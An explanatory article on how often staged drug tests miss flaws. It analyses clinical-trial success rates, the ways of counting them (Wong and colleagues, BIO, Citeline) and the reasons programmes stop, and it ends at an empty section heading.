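# What drug development failure rates show about how often staged tests miss flaws

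## How a drug candidate is tested, and what it means for a test to miss a flaw

A drug candidate is a molecule or biological product being tested as a possible medicine. Researchers test it in stages, first in laboratory dishes, then in animals, and then in three rounds of human trials (Phases I, II and III). A government regulator then decides whether doctors may prescribe it. A programme is the development of one candidate for one disease, and one candidate can have several programmes at once. The later stages cost far more per candidate than the early ones, so companies have a strong incentive to drop bad candidates early.

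Early tests only partly succeed in screening out flawed drug candidates. In *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters*, Wong, Siah and Lo (2018) traced about 41,000 programmes and found that 13.8% of those entering Phase I ended in approval; earlier counts they cite were near 10%. The rest had generally passed laboratory and animal tests before entering human trials, and many had also passed one or two of those trials. Late failures are therefore evidence of how often a staged series of tests misses a hidden flaw, and of how much confidence a candidate deserves when it has passed only the first test.

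### One candidate from the laboratory to the pharmacy

Suppose chemists want to develop a tablet that prevents heart attacks by blocking a protein that raises the level of a harmful fat in the blood. The protein is the drug's target, the component of the body it is meant to act on. The chemists start with assays, laboratory tests that each measure one property. The first assay, which involves no people or animals, measures how tightly each of several thousand molecules binds to the protein. It can identify molecules that don't bind to the target, but it can't show whether blocking the target helps patients. According to Kendall Hunt's *The Prescription Drug Approval Process*, a textbook chapter, of every 5,000 to 10,000 compounds screened, 250 enter preclinical testing, five enter human trials and one wins approval. These are round numbers, useful only as order-of-magnitude estimates.

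The molecules that bind go on to tests in living cells, which check whether they still block the protein there and whether they kill the cells or damage their DNA. Researchers also measure how human and animal tissue breaks each molecule down and how much of it sticks to proteins in the blood. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH guideline M3(R2) on non-clinical safety studies* (2009), a standard shared by Europe, Japan and the United States, lists both measurements among the data that developers should generally have before the first human trial. These tests can reveal that a molecule is a general poison or falls apart too quickly. But cells in a dish have no circulation, no liver to process the drug before it reaches them, and no disease that developed over decades, so the tests can miss flaws that depend on these conditions.

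Animal studies are of two kinds. Efficacy studies test the drug in animals with something like the human disease, in this case perhaps mice with high blood fat, to predict whether it will work in people. Safety studies look for harm. Toxicologists normally use two mammalian species, a rodent and a non-rodent. NC3Rs' *Review of the use of two species in regulatory toxicology studies* gives rats or mice as examples of the first and dogs, minipigs or monkeys as examples of the second. Toxicologists check the drug's effects on the heart and circulation, the central nervous system and breathing. They also give repeated doses, often up to the highest dose the animals can tolerate or about 50 times the exposure expected in patients, and look for organ damage. Under the European Medicines Agency guideline, the length of these repeated-dose studies depends on the length of the human trial. Two weeks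 of dosing supports a two-week trial, while a trial longer than six months generally requires six months of dosing in rodents and nine in non-rodents. The studies are usually not very large, according to the University of Florida's *Drug development overview*.

Animal tests can reveal organ damage, seizures and a disturbed heartbeat. They are also the main check for a few flaws that no trial could ethically look for directly in people. EUPATI's *The Predictive Value of Non-Clinical Testing*, a training text for patients, names effects on cancer and reproduction, and adds that animal data may guide doctors on these long after approval.

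Phase I is the first use in humans. The US regulation, eCFR's *Phases of an investigation*, gives the usual number of participants as 20 to 80. They are often healthy volunteers, though cancer drugs are tested in patients who have the cancer the drug is meant to treat. Over several months, researchers raise the dose step by step and record side effects and blood levels. If possible, they also gather early evidence on effectiveness, but they can gather little for the heart tablet because healthy volunteers are unlikely to have heart attacks during the trial. The flaws researchers can find at this stage are that people cannot tolerate a useful dose and that the body clears the drug before it can act.

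Phase II moves to people with the disease, up to several hundred of them, and usually compares the drug with a placebo or another treatment. The eCFR text gives its purpose as evaluating effectiveness, along with common short-term side effects. But the US regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), writes in *Step 3* of its public guide to clinical research that Phase II studies "aren't large enough to show whether the drug will be beneficial." In practice, a Phase II trial helps a company decide whether a candidate deserves a much larger trial. A few hundred patients followed for a year would have too few heart attacks to compare, so the researchers testing the tablet would probably measure blood fat as a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about. The trial can expose a tablet that fails to lower blood fat, but a tablet that lowers blood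 fat without preventing heart attacks will look like a success.

Researchers count heart attacks only in Phase III. The FDA says Phase III trials enroll 300 to 3,000 participants and last one to four years, while Merck Manuals' *From Laboratory to Medicine Cabinet* says they can enroll as many as 30,000. This stage also produces most of the safety data. A Phase III trial can show that a drug does nothing for the outcome that matters, that it is no better than an existing treatment, or that it causes harms too uncommon or too slow to show up in the smaller trials.

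In regulatory review, officials examine the existing evidence without testing the drug on new subjects. They decide whether the evidence shows that the drug works and whether its benefits outweigh its risks. They can catch a badly run trial or a benefit too small to matter to patients, but they cannot catch a harm that no trial measured.

The amount of evidence the FDA requires is changing. Its public guide still calls for two large controlled trials. The FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guidance from June, explains how one trial plus confirmatory evidence can be enough. Lawyers disagree about how big a change this is. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) treats the single trial as the new default, while Mondaq's *FDA Emphasizes Totality-of-the-evidence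 Approach In Revised "substantial Evidence" Draft Guidance* (2026) finds no explicit endorsement of one. Practice had shifted well before the draft. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, found that from 2017 new approvals were most often based on one study.

After approval, companies may run Phase IV studies in several thousand people, and more ordinary patients begin taking the drug than any trial could enroll. Some flaws are found only then, including very rare side effects and harms that take many years to appear.

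### Miss rate and flawed share

A drug candidate is flawed if full testing would show that it lacks acceptable benefit or safety in its intended patients, and sound otherwise. The same molecule can therefore be flawed as a heart drug and sound as a treatment for something else. Whether a candidate reaches the market doesn't determine whether it is flawed, since a company can abandon a sound candidate because it ran out of money, and a regulator can approve a flawed one.

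The miss rate of a testing stage is the proportion of flawed candidates that pass it. The flawed share is the proportion of passing candidates that are flawed. People often confuse the two, and the resulting error can be very large.

Suppose 100 candidates enter a stage, of which 10 are sound, with these invented results:

| | Enter | Pass | Stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Flawed | 90 | 18 | 72 |
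| All | 100 | 27 | 73 |

The stage let through 18 of 90 flawed candidates, a miss rate of 20%, which is fairly good. Yet 18 of the 27 candidates that passed, or 67%, were flawed, because most of the candidates that entered the stage were flawed.

The base rate is the share of candidates that are sound before the test, here 10%. If it were 50% with the same test, 45 sound candidates would pass along with 10 flawed ones. The flawed share of passing candidates would drop to 18%, although the miss rate would still be 20%.

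In clinical trial statistics, the miss rate is easily confused with the share of passing drugs that are flawed. Mondaq's *FDA Announces A Single Pivotal Trial As The New Default Standard* gives the chance that an inert substance passes one trial as 250 in 10,000, and the chance that it passes two as six in 10,000. These are miss rates for one kind of flaw, a complete lack of effect. The share of useless drugs among those that pass a single trial can be much higher than 2.5%, because it also depends on how many of the drugs tested are inert. If all 10,000 of a company's candidates were inert, about 250 would pass, and all of those would be useless.

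The FDA also notes in its draft guidance that the chance of wrongly concluding that a drug works depends on how likely the drug was, before the trial, to work, as well as on the trial's statistical properties. It warns that a single trial at the usual significance threshold may not protect enough against this error when that prior probability is low, for instance because nobody understands the disease well.

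If most of the candidates that pass one stage turn out to be flawed at the next, that tells us the flawed share among them, but not the first stage's miss rate. If the 27 survivors in the table went through a perfect second test, two thirds of them would fail. Treating that fraction as the first test's miss rate would overstate the miss rate more than threefold. Calculating the miss rate from the flawed share requires the base rate, which is hard to find because companies do not usually test rejected candidates in patients.

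No perfect second test exists, and Scannell and Bosley (2016) account for this in their model of drug research in *When Quality Beats Quantity*. (They call the miss rate the false positive rate and the flawed share the false discovery rate.) Researchers check assay results against animal studies, and animal results against human trials, but each of these only approximates whether a candidate is sound. Scannell and Bosley use the term predictive validity for how closely a test's ranking of candidates matches the ranking from a later, more definitive measure. An assay can agree closely with an animal study and still have almost no predictive validity for patients. Such an assay will look successful for years while doing almost nothing to raise the proportion of sound candidates.

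### Flaws that a test could not have found

The miss rate defined above counts every flawed candidate that passes, whatever its flaw, so it combines two very different situations.

In the first case, toxicologists dose rats and dogs for months and find no liver damage, but the drug then injures patients' livers. The animal test was meant to find this flaw and missed it. In the second, volunteers in Phase I tolerate the heart tablet well, but Phase III shows that it prevents no heart attacks. Phase I still worked as intended, because its main purpose was to find out whether people could take the drug safely and what their bodies did with it.

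Researchers look for side effects in Phase I, but the trials are usually too small to reveal rare ones. If a drug seriously harms one person in 1,000, there is about a 92% chance that it will harm none of 80 volunteers. Among 3,000 patients in Phase III, there is about a 95% chance of at least one case, though a single case may be hard to attribute to the drug. Similarly, two weeks of dosing in animals cannot reveal damage that takes a year to appear, however carefully the pathologists look.

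For each stage, it makes sense to count both the flawed candidates it passes and how many of those had flaws it could have revealed. Phase I may pass many flawed candidates but few whose flaws it could have revealed. The second count is more useful for improving Phase I trials, because measuring side effects in healthy people more carefully won't show whether a tablet prevents heart attacks.

To someone judging the candidate, it doesn't matter whether an earlier test failed to detect a problem or was unable to detect it, because the tablet is useless either way. A pass is direct evidence only against flaws the test could have revealed, and a binding assay can reveal very few. Its result can raise the odds that a molecule will help patients only to the extent that binding to the target is correlated with helping them, which the assay does not measure.

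## Success rates at each stage and how they are counted

A widely used set of success rates comes from the *New Clinical Development Success Rates 2011-2020 Report*. BIO, the American biotechnology industry's trade association, produced it with Informa Pharma Intelligence and QLS Advisors, using Biomedtracker, a commercial database that follows programmes from stage to stage. The sample was 12,728 phase transitions in 9,704 programmes at 1,779 companies, according to Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues (2025) in *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies*. A phase transition is a programme's exit from a stage, either to the next stage or out of development.

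Of the programmes that left Phase I, 52.0% went on to Phase II. Only 28.9% of those leaving Phase II went on to Phase III, and 57.8% of those leaving Phase III led to an application for approval. Regulators approved 90.6% of the applications. Multiplying the four rates gives the likelihood of approval for a programme entering Phase I:

0.520 × 0.289 × 0.578 × 0.906 = 0.079, or 7.9%

At these rates, 520 of every 1,000 programmes that enter Phase I reach Phase II, 150 reach Phase III, 87 reach a regulator and 79 win approval. Phases I and II account for 850 of the 921 failures. Only 63 programmes fail in Phase III, but that is 42% of those that reach it.

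These numbers combine separate success rates for each phase, rather than tracking 1,000 programmes from start to finish. Wong and colleagues put the median length of a trial at 1.6 years in Phase I, 2.9 in Phase II and 3.8 in Phase III, so most programmes that left Phase I late in the decade could not have left Phase III before the decade ended. The Phase I and Phase III rates therefore describe largely different drugs. Demographers calculate life expectancy similarly, by chaining together one year's death rates at every age. The method works well if the rates are stable but misleads if they are changing.

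Citeline, which now runs Biomedtracker, updated the estimate in *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (2024). The likelihood of approval for 2014–2023 is 6.7%, based on 10,954 programmes. A summary with the same title from Norstella, Citeline's parent company, gives the stage rates as 47%, 28%, 55% and 92%.

Failures at one stage are evidence about the tests before it, so a counting method that gives higher success rates at later stages makes the earlier tests look better. The choice of method greatly affects these rates.

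### Two answers from one database

Wong and colleagues found a 13.8% likelihood of approval for 2000–2015, nearly twice BIO's figure. But when they calculated the rate a second way from the same data, they got 6.9%.

The difference starts with gaps in the records. For many programmes the database contains a Phase II trial but no Phase I trial, or a Phase III trial but no Phase II. Wong and colleagues assume that every programme goes through all three phases in order, so if they find a programme in Phase III, they infer that it passed Phases I and II, even if the database lacks those trials.

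For any one phase, let S be the number of programmes that have a recorded trial in that phase and moved on. Let M be the number of passes inferred from a later trial, and let T be the number of programmes that stopped. Programmes still running in the phase belong to none of these groups. With the notation simplified, the two methods are:

phase-by-phase rate = S / (S + T)

path-by-path rate = (S + M) / (S + M + T)

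Both methods count the same failures, but the path-by-path method also adds the inferred passes to the numerator and denominator of the success rate, which always raises it.

We can estimate from the published rates how many Phase I passes Wong and colleagues inferred. Under the path-by-path method, 41,040 programmes finished Phase I and 66.4% moved on, so about 13,800 stopped. Under the phase-by-phase method, only 38.8% moved on, so the same 13,800 failures must be 61.2% of the total, which must be about 22,500. The other 18,500 programmes, 45% of the 41,040, have an inferred Phase I pass and no Phase I trial on record. They make up about two thirds of the programmes counted as passing Phase I.

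Some of those trials took place but never reached the database, and others probably never happened. Wong and colleagues classify a combined Phase I/II trial as Phase II, so a programme that began with one is counted as having passed a separate Phase I. Once a company has shown that a drug is tolerable in one disease, it can often start in Phase II for another, and that second programme never risked failing Phase I. Companies sometimes skip Phase II as well, as Biogen did with its Alzheimer's drug aducanumab. Wong and colleagues argue that a company skips Phase II because its Phase I data are compelling, so counting the programme as having passed may not be a bad approximation.

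A harder problem is that an unrecorded trial can be inferred only if it succeeded, because a programme that failed does not appear in a later phase. The path-by-path rate is right if the database contains every failure, while the phase-by-phase rate is right if unrecorded trials failed as often as recorded ones.

Wong and colleagues prefer the path-by-path rate because they think their records are fairly complete, now that major medical journals publish only trials registered in advance. There is less reason to be confident that the Phase I records are complete.

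Schuhmacher and colleagues found that companies tend to enter the bare minimum about Phase I trials in ClinicalTrials.gov, the main public registry, to keep information from competitors. The true rate probably lies between the two.

The choice of years explains little of the gap between studies. When Wong and colleagues restricted their data to 2006–2015, the period of an earlier Biomedtracker study, their estimate of the likelihood of approval fell by only 0.6 percentage points, to about 13.2%. The Biomedtracker study found 9.6% for the same years.

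### Programmes that are still running

The published path-by-path rates (66.4%, 58.3% and 59.0%) multiply to 22.8%, well above the stated 13.8%. Part of the discrepancy is almost certainly a misprint in the Phase II rate. The 58.3% is identical to the rate for infectious diseases in the same paper, while the average across all nine disease groups, weighted by their size, is 48.6%. With 48.6% for Phase II, the product is 19.0%.

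The rest of the gap comes from programmes that hadn't finished when the data ended in October 2015. Wong and colleagues publish the number of programmes with a known outcome in each phase, and the other figures below follow from their rates, with the Phase II rate corrected:

| | Phase I | Phase II | Phase III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entered | 41,040 | 27,250 | 10,290 |
| Still running | already excluded | 6,070 | 2,760 |
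| Outcome known | 41,040 | 21,180 | 7,532 |
| Moved on or won approval | 27,250 | 10,290 | 4,440 |

For each phase's own rate (their equation 3.2), Wong and colleagues leave out the programmes still running in that phase. For the overall rate (equation 3.3), they take the programmes that entered Phase I, subtract those still running in any phase, and divide the approvals by what remains:

4,440 / (41,040 − 6,070 − 2,760) = 13.8%

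Subtracting programmes that are still running makes the pass rates look too low. A programme in Phase II has already passed Phase I, so subtracting it removes a Phase I success, while every Phase I failure stays in the count. Among the 32,210 programmes that remain, 57% passed Phase I, compared with 66% of the full group. The Phase II pass rate drops in the same way, from 49% to 41%.

If the running programmes instead succeed as often as the finished ones did, about 1,740 of those in Phase II and 1,630 of those in Phase III would win approval. Adding them to the 4,440 gives 7,810 approvals out of 41,040 programmes, or 19.0%, which equals the product of the phase rates. So 13.8% is too low if the inferred passes are accepted. The reconstruction also reproduces the published overall rates for cancer drugs (3.4%) and metabolic drugs (19.6%), which is good evidence that it matches what Wong and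 colleagues did.

The doubling from 6.9% to 13.8% is therefore the net result of two opposite effects. Inferring the missing trials raises the rate from 6.9% to 19.0%, and subtracting the running programmes from the starting group brings it back down to 13.8%. (The phase-by-phase rates contain an apparent misprint too. The published Phase II rate is 38.2%, but an overall rate of 6.9% requires about 30%.)

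Researchers also need a rule for deciding when a programme has stopped. Wong and colleagues treat a programme as stopped if nothing follows within 360 days of the end of Phase I, 540 days of Phase II or 900 days of Phase III. A success enters the count as soon as the next trial begins, but a failure enters only after the waiting period. This makes success rates for the most recent years look too high, which is why Wong and colleagues warn readers about their 2015 figure.

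A fixed waiting period can also produce the opposite error, because a company that pauses for two years after Phase I and then resumes will at first appear to have given up. This error may be getting more common, since the gaps between trials grew by three months, according to the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026).

### Counting programmes or molecules

Suppose a company tests one molecule against ten cancers and wins approval for one of them. Its success rate is 10% if each cancer counts as a separate programme, and 100% if the molecule is counted once.

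Many studies report one success rate for all indications, meaning every disease in which a company tries a drug, and another for lead indications, meaning only the main disease for each drug. Wong and colleagues find 13.8% for all indications and 21.6% for lead indications, with the widest gap in cancer. The Biomedtracker study of 2003–2011 found 10.4% and 15.3%. Multiplying Wong and colleagues' phase rates for lead indications, which stops programmes that are still running from distorting the total, gives 28.7%. Estimates from a single database can therefore range from 6.9% to 28.7%.

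The right unit to count depends on which test is being judged. Animal safety studies mostly examine the molecule, so a safe molecule that fails to shrink ten kinds of tumour should not count as ten failures against them. Evidence that a drug works is specific to a disease, so each programme is a separate prediction that can be wrong. Counting only lead indications also makes success rates look higher, because companies tend to put their best prospect first.

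Schuhmacher and colleagues counted molecules and ignored trial phases. They found 2,092 active ingredients in trials run by 18 large companies between 2006 and 2022, and 274 first approvals of new drugs at the same companies. Their success rate of 14.3% is the unweighted average of the 18 company rates, which range from 8.1% at AbbVie to 22.8% at Amgen. Dividing all the approvals by all the ingredients gives a lower rate, 13.1%, partly because Pfizer and Roche, which tested the most ingredients, each had a rate of 11.5%.

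They describe this ratio as unbiased, and it does avoid the problem of skipped and merged phases, but it has other biases. A molecule that entered Phase I in 2020 had almost no chance of approval by 2022, so counting it lowers the rate. Acquisitions probably raise the rate. Schuhmacher and colleagues report that large companies got 65% of their newly approved drugs from outside between 2015 and 2021, mostly from biotechnology firms. A molecule that a large company buys after a successful Phase II trial has already passed the riskiest stages, and similar molecules that failed at other small firms are not counted.

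The main estimates compare as follows. All rates are percentages, and "III to approval" combines the end of Phase III with regulatory review.

| Source and years | What it counts | How it gets the overall rate | I to II | II to III | III to approval | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIO, 2011–2020 | Programmes, all indications | Multiplies stage rates | 52.0 | 28.9 | 52.4 | 7.9 |
| Citeline, 2014–2023 | Programmes, all indications | Multiplies stage rates | 47 | 28 | 51 | 6.7 |
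| Wong and colleagues, 2000–2015, phase-by-phase | Programmes, all indications | Multiplies rates from recorded trials | 38.8 | about 30 (implied) | 59.0 | 6.9 |
| Wong and colleagues, 2000–2015, path-by-path | Programmes, all indications, with inferred passes | Approvals divided by starters, minus running programmes | 66.4 | 48.6 (corrected) | 59.0 | 13.8 |
| Wong and colleagues, 2000–2015, path-by-path | Programmes, lead indications, with inferred passes | Approvals divided by starters, minus running programmes | 75.8 | 55.9 | 67.7 | 21.6 |
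| Schuhmacher and colleagues, 2006–2022 | Molecules at 18 large companies | First approvals divided by molecules in trials, averaged over companies | – | – | – | 14.3 |

### Whether success rates have risen or fallen

*Need for NAMs* (Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues, 2026) covers the longest period, with 60 estimates from 25 publications covering 1963 to 2017. The average likelihood of approval was about 10% in the 1960s, rose to about 20% in the 1980s, and fell back to about 9% in the 2000s and 2010s. Several authors belong to organisations that oppose animal experiments or develop alternatives to them, but the team registered its protocol before collecting the data.

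The peak in the 1980s may be partly an artefact. The older estimates mostly come from company surveys, often of fewer than 100 drugs, while the later ones come from databases with thousands. Filipova and colleagues average them all without weighting, regardless of method. The choice of source can matter a lot, since two estimates in their collection for overlapping periods differ by nearly as much as the whole decline since the 1980s. The success rate was 11% in an estimate for 1991–2000 from ten American and European firms, and 19% in one for 1989–2002 from the ten largest American firms.

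The evidence for a decline since the early 2000s is better, because Biomedtracker's analysts have made roughly the same calculation four times. The likelihood of approval was 10.4% for 2003–2011, 9.6% for 2006–2015, 7.9% for 2011–2020 and 6.7% for 2014–2023. These periods overlap heavily, so the averages smooth out year-to-year changes. In Norstella's three-year groups, the Phase I success rate drops from over 75% in 2006–08 to below 40% in the latest group.

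Norstella attributes part of this drop to companies measuring early signs of effectiveness in Phase I and abandoning weak drugs sooner. Success rates in Phases II and III also fell, though by less, whereas earlier screening alone should have raised them by sending stronger candidates forward. Norstella also points to harder diseases and to crowded markets, where companies drop drugs that won't be the first or best of their kind.

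The fall in the success rate per programme is weak evidence that laboratory and animal tests have got worse. The Biomedtracker studies covered 7,455 programmes for 2006–2015 and 10,954 for 2014–2023. If companies now try each molecule in more diseases, the rate can fall even if every test works as well as before.

Wong and colleagues found a similar decline, from 11.2% in 2005 to 5.2% in 2013, and then a recovery. That recovery ends with the 2015 figure they warn about, and the later Biomedtracker averages show no lasting improvement.

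The IQVIA Institute, the research arm of a company that runs clinical trials for drug makers and sells data about them, reported that success rates rose in 2023, particularly in Phases I and III and in regulatory review. Its *Global Trends in R&D 2025* (2025) reported a further improvement in Phase III in 2024. *Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal on AI-Enabled Programs* (Roland, 2026) describes industry-wide success rates in 2025 as unchanged from the year before, despite better Phase I results in a small group of AI-enabled programmes. These findings do not contradict Citeline's falling average, which covers the ten years to 2023.

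IQVIA's statements about productivity are harder to reconcile. The IQVIA Institute reported in 2026 that the earlier improvement in productivity "was not sustained." Yet IQVIA executive Brian O'Dwyer writes in *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026) that productivity improved in 2025 because of stronger late-stage performance. IQVIA's productivity index combines success rates with the length and complexity of trials, so it can rise or fall while the success rate stays the same. Roland's statement is more directly about success, but it doesn't include an industry-wide percentage, so it doesn't show whether the rate has settled nearer to 6.7% or to the 10% of the early 2000s.

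## Why programmes stop, and which stops reveal a missed flaw

A phase-transition rate counts every stopped programme as a failure, whether the drug damaged patients' livers or the company ran out of money. Of these two reasons, only the liver damage shows that earlier tests missed a flaw in the drug. We therefore can't use failure rates to judge the tests unless we know why the programmes stopped.

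Some programmes stop because the drug candidate doesn't work, is toxic or behaves badly in the body, for instance when the liver clears it before it can act. Others may stop for reasons unrelated to the candidate, such as when a company struggles to recruit patients, runs short of money or decides to concentrate on other diseases.

### The reasons on record

Hwang, Carpenter and colleagues (2016), in *Failure of Investigational Drugs in Late-Stage Clinical Development*, followed 640 new drugs and biological products that entered Phase III or an equivalent trial between 1998 and 2008, counting only the main disease for each. By the end of 2015, 344 (54%) had failed. The team searched company filings, press releases and transcripts of investor calls for the main reason for each failure. They attributed 195 failures (57%) to inadequate efficacy, 59 (17%) to safety and 74 (22%) to commercial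 or other strategic reasons, and found no reason for the other 16.

Ten of the safety failures involved extra deaths, and 18 involved serious harms such as cancer, stroke and sepsis. Another five came from long-term preclinical studies that found cancer or other serious effects, but only after the drugs had reached their largest human trials.

Other researchers have counted failures over shorter periods. *Phase II failures*, an analysis by Thomson Reuters, covers 2008–2010. *Drug Development and the Use of Induced Pluripotent Stem Cell-Derived Cardiomyocytes*, a review of tests on heart cells, reports two later counts. The percentages below are shares of the failures with a known reason, so they exclude the 16 unexplained failures counted by Hwang and colleagues.

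| Failures counted | Total | Reason known | Efficacy | Safety | All other reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase III, trials begun 1998–2008 | 344 | 328 | 59% | 18% | 23% |
| Phase II, 2008–2010 | 108 | 87 | 51% | 19% | 30% |
| Phases II and III, 2011–2012 | 148 | 105 | 56% | 28% | 16% |
| Phases II and III, 2013–2015 | 218 | 174 | 52% | 24% | 24% |

Efficacy and safety together account for 70% to 84% of these failures. Shih and colleagues (2018) attribute a steady 50–60% of Phase II and III failures between 2008 and 2015 to lack of efficacy. They see early signs that toxicity now stops fewer drugs in human trials, because companies look for it sooner.

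Few of the failures in these counts are put down to poor pharmacokinetics, meaning how the body absorbs, distributes and clears a drug. Hingorani, Kuan and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the odds of drug development success through human genomics*, write that lack of efficacy has overtaken both poor pharmacokinetics and toxicity as the main reason for late failure. Pharmacokinetic problems are more likely to stop a drug in Phase I.

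Filipova and colleagues studied all the clinical phases using 36 datasets from 1963 to 2016. On average, 77% of failures had a biological reason, which for them includes poor behaviour in the body. Individual datasets ranged from 52% to 100%. Like their success rates, this average is unweighted. They also counted undisclosed reasons as non-biological, which probably understates the biological share.

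### Trials that end early

Registry data look very different. Razuvayevskaya, Lopez and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to sort the reasons researchers gave ClinicalTrials.gov for ending 28,561 trials early (*Genetic factors associated with reasons for clinical trial stoppage*). The most common reason, at 37%, was too few participants. Only 7.6% stopped because the drug seemed not to work or the trial seemed futile, and 3.4% stopped over safety. An earlier team had sorted 3,125 stopped trials by hand and found a clearly negative outcome in 10.8%.

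This is consistent with the 70–84%, because stopping a trial is different from stopping a programme. If a trial runs to its planned end and shows that the drug doesn't work, the registry lists it as completed, so the sample of stopped trials excludes it. Only about 8% of trials end early. A company that can't find enough patients for one trial can also run another and continue the programme.

### Strategic terminations in 2025 and 2026

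Many drug companies have restructured recently. Lanier (2025), in *Biopharma restructurings reflect strategy of short-term pain for long-term gains*, describes a mixture of cost-cutting, clinical failures and changing priorities. If companies were now dropping many more programmes for financial reasons, falling success rates would be weaker evidence about the tests.

The available numbers show no such surge. McKinsey's *How biopharmaceutical leaders optimize their portfolio strategies* reports that leading companies dropped an average of 22% of their programmes a year in 2018–2019 and 21% a year in 2023–2024. Muscara and Noll's *Annual Completed Clinical Trials Report* (2026) counts 1,002 industry trials terminated in 2025, down from 1,153 in 2024. Completed trials also fell, from 4,903 to 4,364, so terminations made up about 19% of all completed and terminated trials in both years.

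Companies do seem to stop some programmes for strategic reasons. In McKinsey's data, individual companies dropped from 11% to 37% of their programmes in a year, and some of those whose rates swung most had just made a big acquisition or cut costs, neither of which changes how well a molecule works.

Announcements often mix the two kinds of stop. In August 2025 Novo Nordisk reported setbacks for five programmes. Two had failed in Phase II, and the company attributed the other three to "portfolio considerations", according to BioCentury's *Pipeline setbacks add to Novo's challenges* (2025). That phrase could apply to a sound drug in a crowded market or a drug with mediocre early data.

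### Why stated reasons are unreliable

Companies choose how to describe their own failures. A company that hopes to sell a molecule, or to raise money for its next one, will prefer to say that it stopped for "strategic" reasons rather than because the drug was "ineffective". *Responsible use of negative research outcomes* adds a competitive motive for keeping failures quiet, since rivals may then waste time and money repeating the mistake. Hwang and colleagues cite a comparison of FDA refusal letters with companies' public announcements, which found that companies often did not adequately disclose why the FDA had turned a drug down.

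Commercial reasons are the least trustworthy explanation for stopping a drug, and the hardest for outsiders to check. Hwang and colleagues found published trial results for only six of the 74 drugs that failed for commercial reasons, compared with about half of those that failed on efficacy or safety.

Even an honest company may have trouble naming a single reason for stopping a programme. Agouron Pharmaceuticals shelved the cancer drug Thymitaq because it was "clearly active" but not enough better than other treatments to justify the cost. *Drug repurposing*, a review of why companies abandon drugs, lists the case under efficacy, but Agouron could as truthfully have called the reason commercial. Whether Thymitaq was flawed depends on whether we compare it with no treatment or with the best one available.

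A weak trial result can also be reported as business news. In May 2025, new data on belrestotug, a cancer drug that GSK was developing with the small company iTeos, showed no meaningful delay in disease progression. GSK left the partnership, and two weeks later iTeos decided to wind down, as BioSpace's *The 5 Most Painful Clinical Trial Failures of 2025* recounts. Hwang and colleagues give bankruptcy as an example of a commercial failure, so someone who knew only that iTeos had closed could easily put belrestotug in that category.

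How a study defines failure can matter even more than how a company words its reasons for stopping. Tillie, Parker and Feld (2016), in *Clinical Trial Risk in Hepatitis C*, call a failure medical if the drug missed its main goal or had significant safety problems, and commercial if they found no further development for two years. By that rule, only 15 of 123 compounds failed medically, and commercial failures outnumbered medical ones by more than two to one in every phase. If a company saw poor results and dropped a drug without saying why, the drug would count as a commercial failure.

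One way to estimate how many flaws these labels hide is to compare small companies with large ones. In Hwang and colleagues' data, commercial reasons account for 32% of failures at companies with revenue below $1 billion and 12% at larger ones. At the 12% rate, small companies would have had about 20 commercial failures instead of 53. If flaws caused the other 33, then 45% of all 74 commercial failures are mislabelled. (This calculation is not in the study.) But small companies run out of money more often, so many of the 33 probably did stop for commercial reasons.

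The other way is to look at whether a drug has genetic support, meaning that natural variants in the gene for its target affect people's risk of the disease. Drugs with such support are more likely to progress. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues found that trials stopped for negative results had genetic support less often than other trials, and so did trials stopped for poor recruitment or business reasons. Trials stopped by the COVID-19 pandemic, which had nothing to do with the drugs' merits, showed no such shortfall. They infer that some teams had lost confidence in the drug, whatever reason they gave. The inference is plausible but indirect, because diseases also differ in how hard it is to recruit patients and in how well geneticists understand them, and these differences could contribute to the pattern.

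Regulators' files are more trustworthy than company statements. Sacks, Shamsuddin and colleagues (2014), in *Scientific and Regulatory Reasons for Delay and Denial of FDA Approval*, took their reasons from the FDA's letters and reviews. But few failed programmes reach regulatory review. At BIO's rates, 921 of every 1,000 programmes entering Phase I fail, and regulators reject only about 8 of those.

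### Sound candidates that fail

The errors described so far mostly hide flaws. A company makes the opposite error when it drops a sound candidate because the trial was too small, used the wrong dose or enrolled the wrong patients.

A drug can aim at the right target and still fail because too little of it reaches that target. But Hingorani and colleagues describe an efficacy failure as "effectively an expensive demonstration that the target plays no role in the disease", and their model assumes that choosing the wrong target is the only cause of clinical failure. They call some of their assumptions oversimplifications, and this one certainly is.

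Chance alone will sink some sound drugs. A trial's power is the probability that it detects a real effect of the size its designers expect. Let p be the base rate, β the share of sound candidates that fail (one minus the power), and α the miss rate. Then

sound share of failures = pβ / (pβ + (1 − p)(1 − α))

Suppose a trial has a 2.5% chance of passing a flawed candidate (α) and an 80% chance of passing a sound one (power). If half the candidates are sound, 17% of those that fail are sound. If a fifth are sound, the figure drops to 5%. If half are sound but the power is 50%, it rises to 34%. These are illustrative calculations, not measurements.

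The formula assumes that the trial tests the right dose in the right patients. Suppose a drug helps only the fifth of patients who have a certain mutation, but the company enrolls everyone. The average benefit would be a fifth of the benefit to patients with the mutation, and the trial would need about 25 times as many participants to detect it as a trial that enrolled only those patients. The trial would probably fail, even though the drug works well for people whom a simple test could identify.

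Mahlich, Bartol and Dheban (2021), in *Can adaptive clinical trials help to solve the productivity crisis*, consider how many such drugs better trials could save. Adaptive trials let researchers add participants partway through, or narrow enrolment to the patients who seem to benefit. The three, two of whom worked at the drug company Janssen, assume but do not show that such designs could raise the Phase III success rate from 62% to between 70% and 80%. That would save 21% to 47% of the drugs that now fail in Phase III. But an 80% success rate is possible only if nearly 80% of the drugs entering Phase III really work. They acknowledge that an effect seen midway through a trial may shrink by the end.

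Measuring directly how often trials reject sound drugs would mean repeating failed trials with more patients, other doses or better-chosen participants. Companies rarely pay for that, and when they do, they pick the drugs that looked most promising, so the success rate of second attempts is weak evidence about the other failed drugs. A failed drug's later success in another disease doesn't show that it was sound for its original patients.

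### A corrected share

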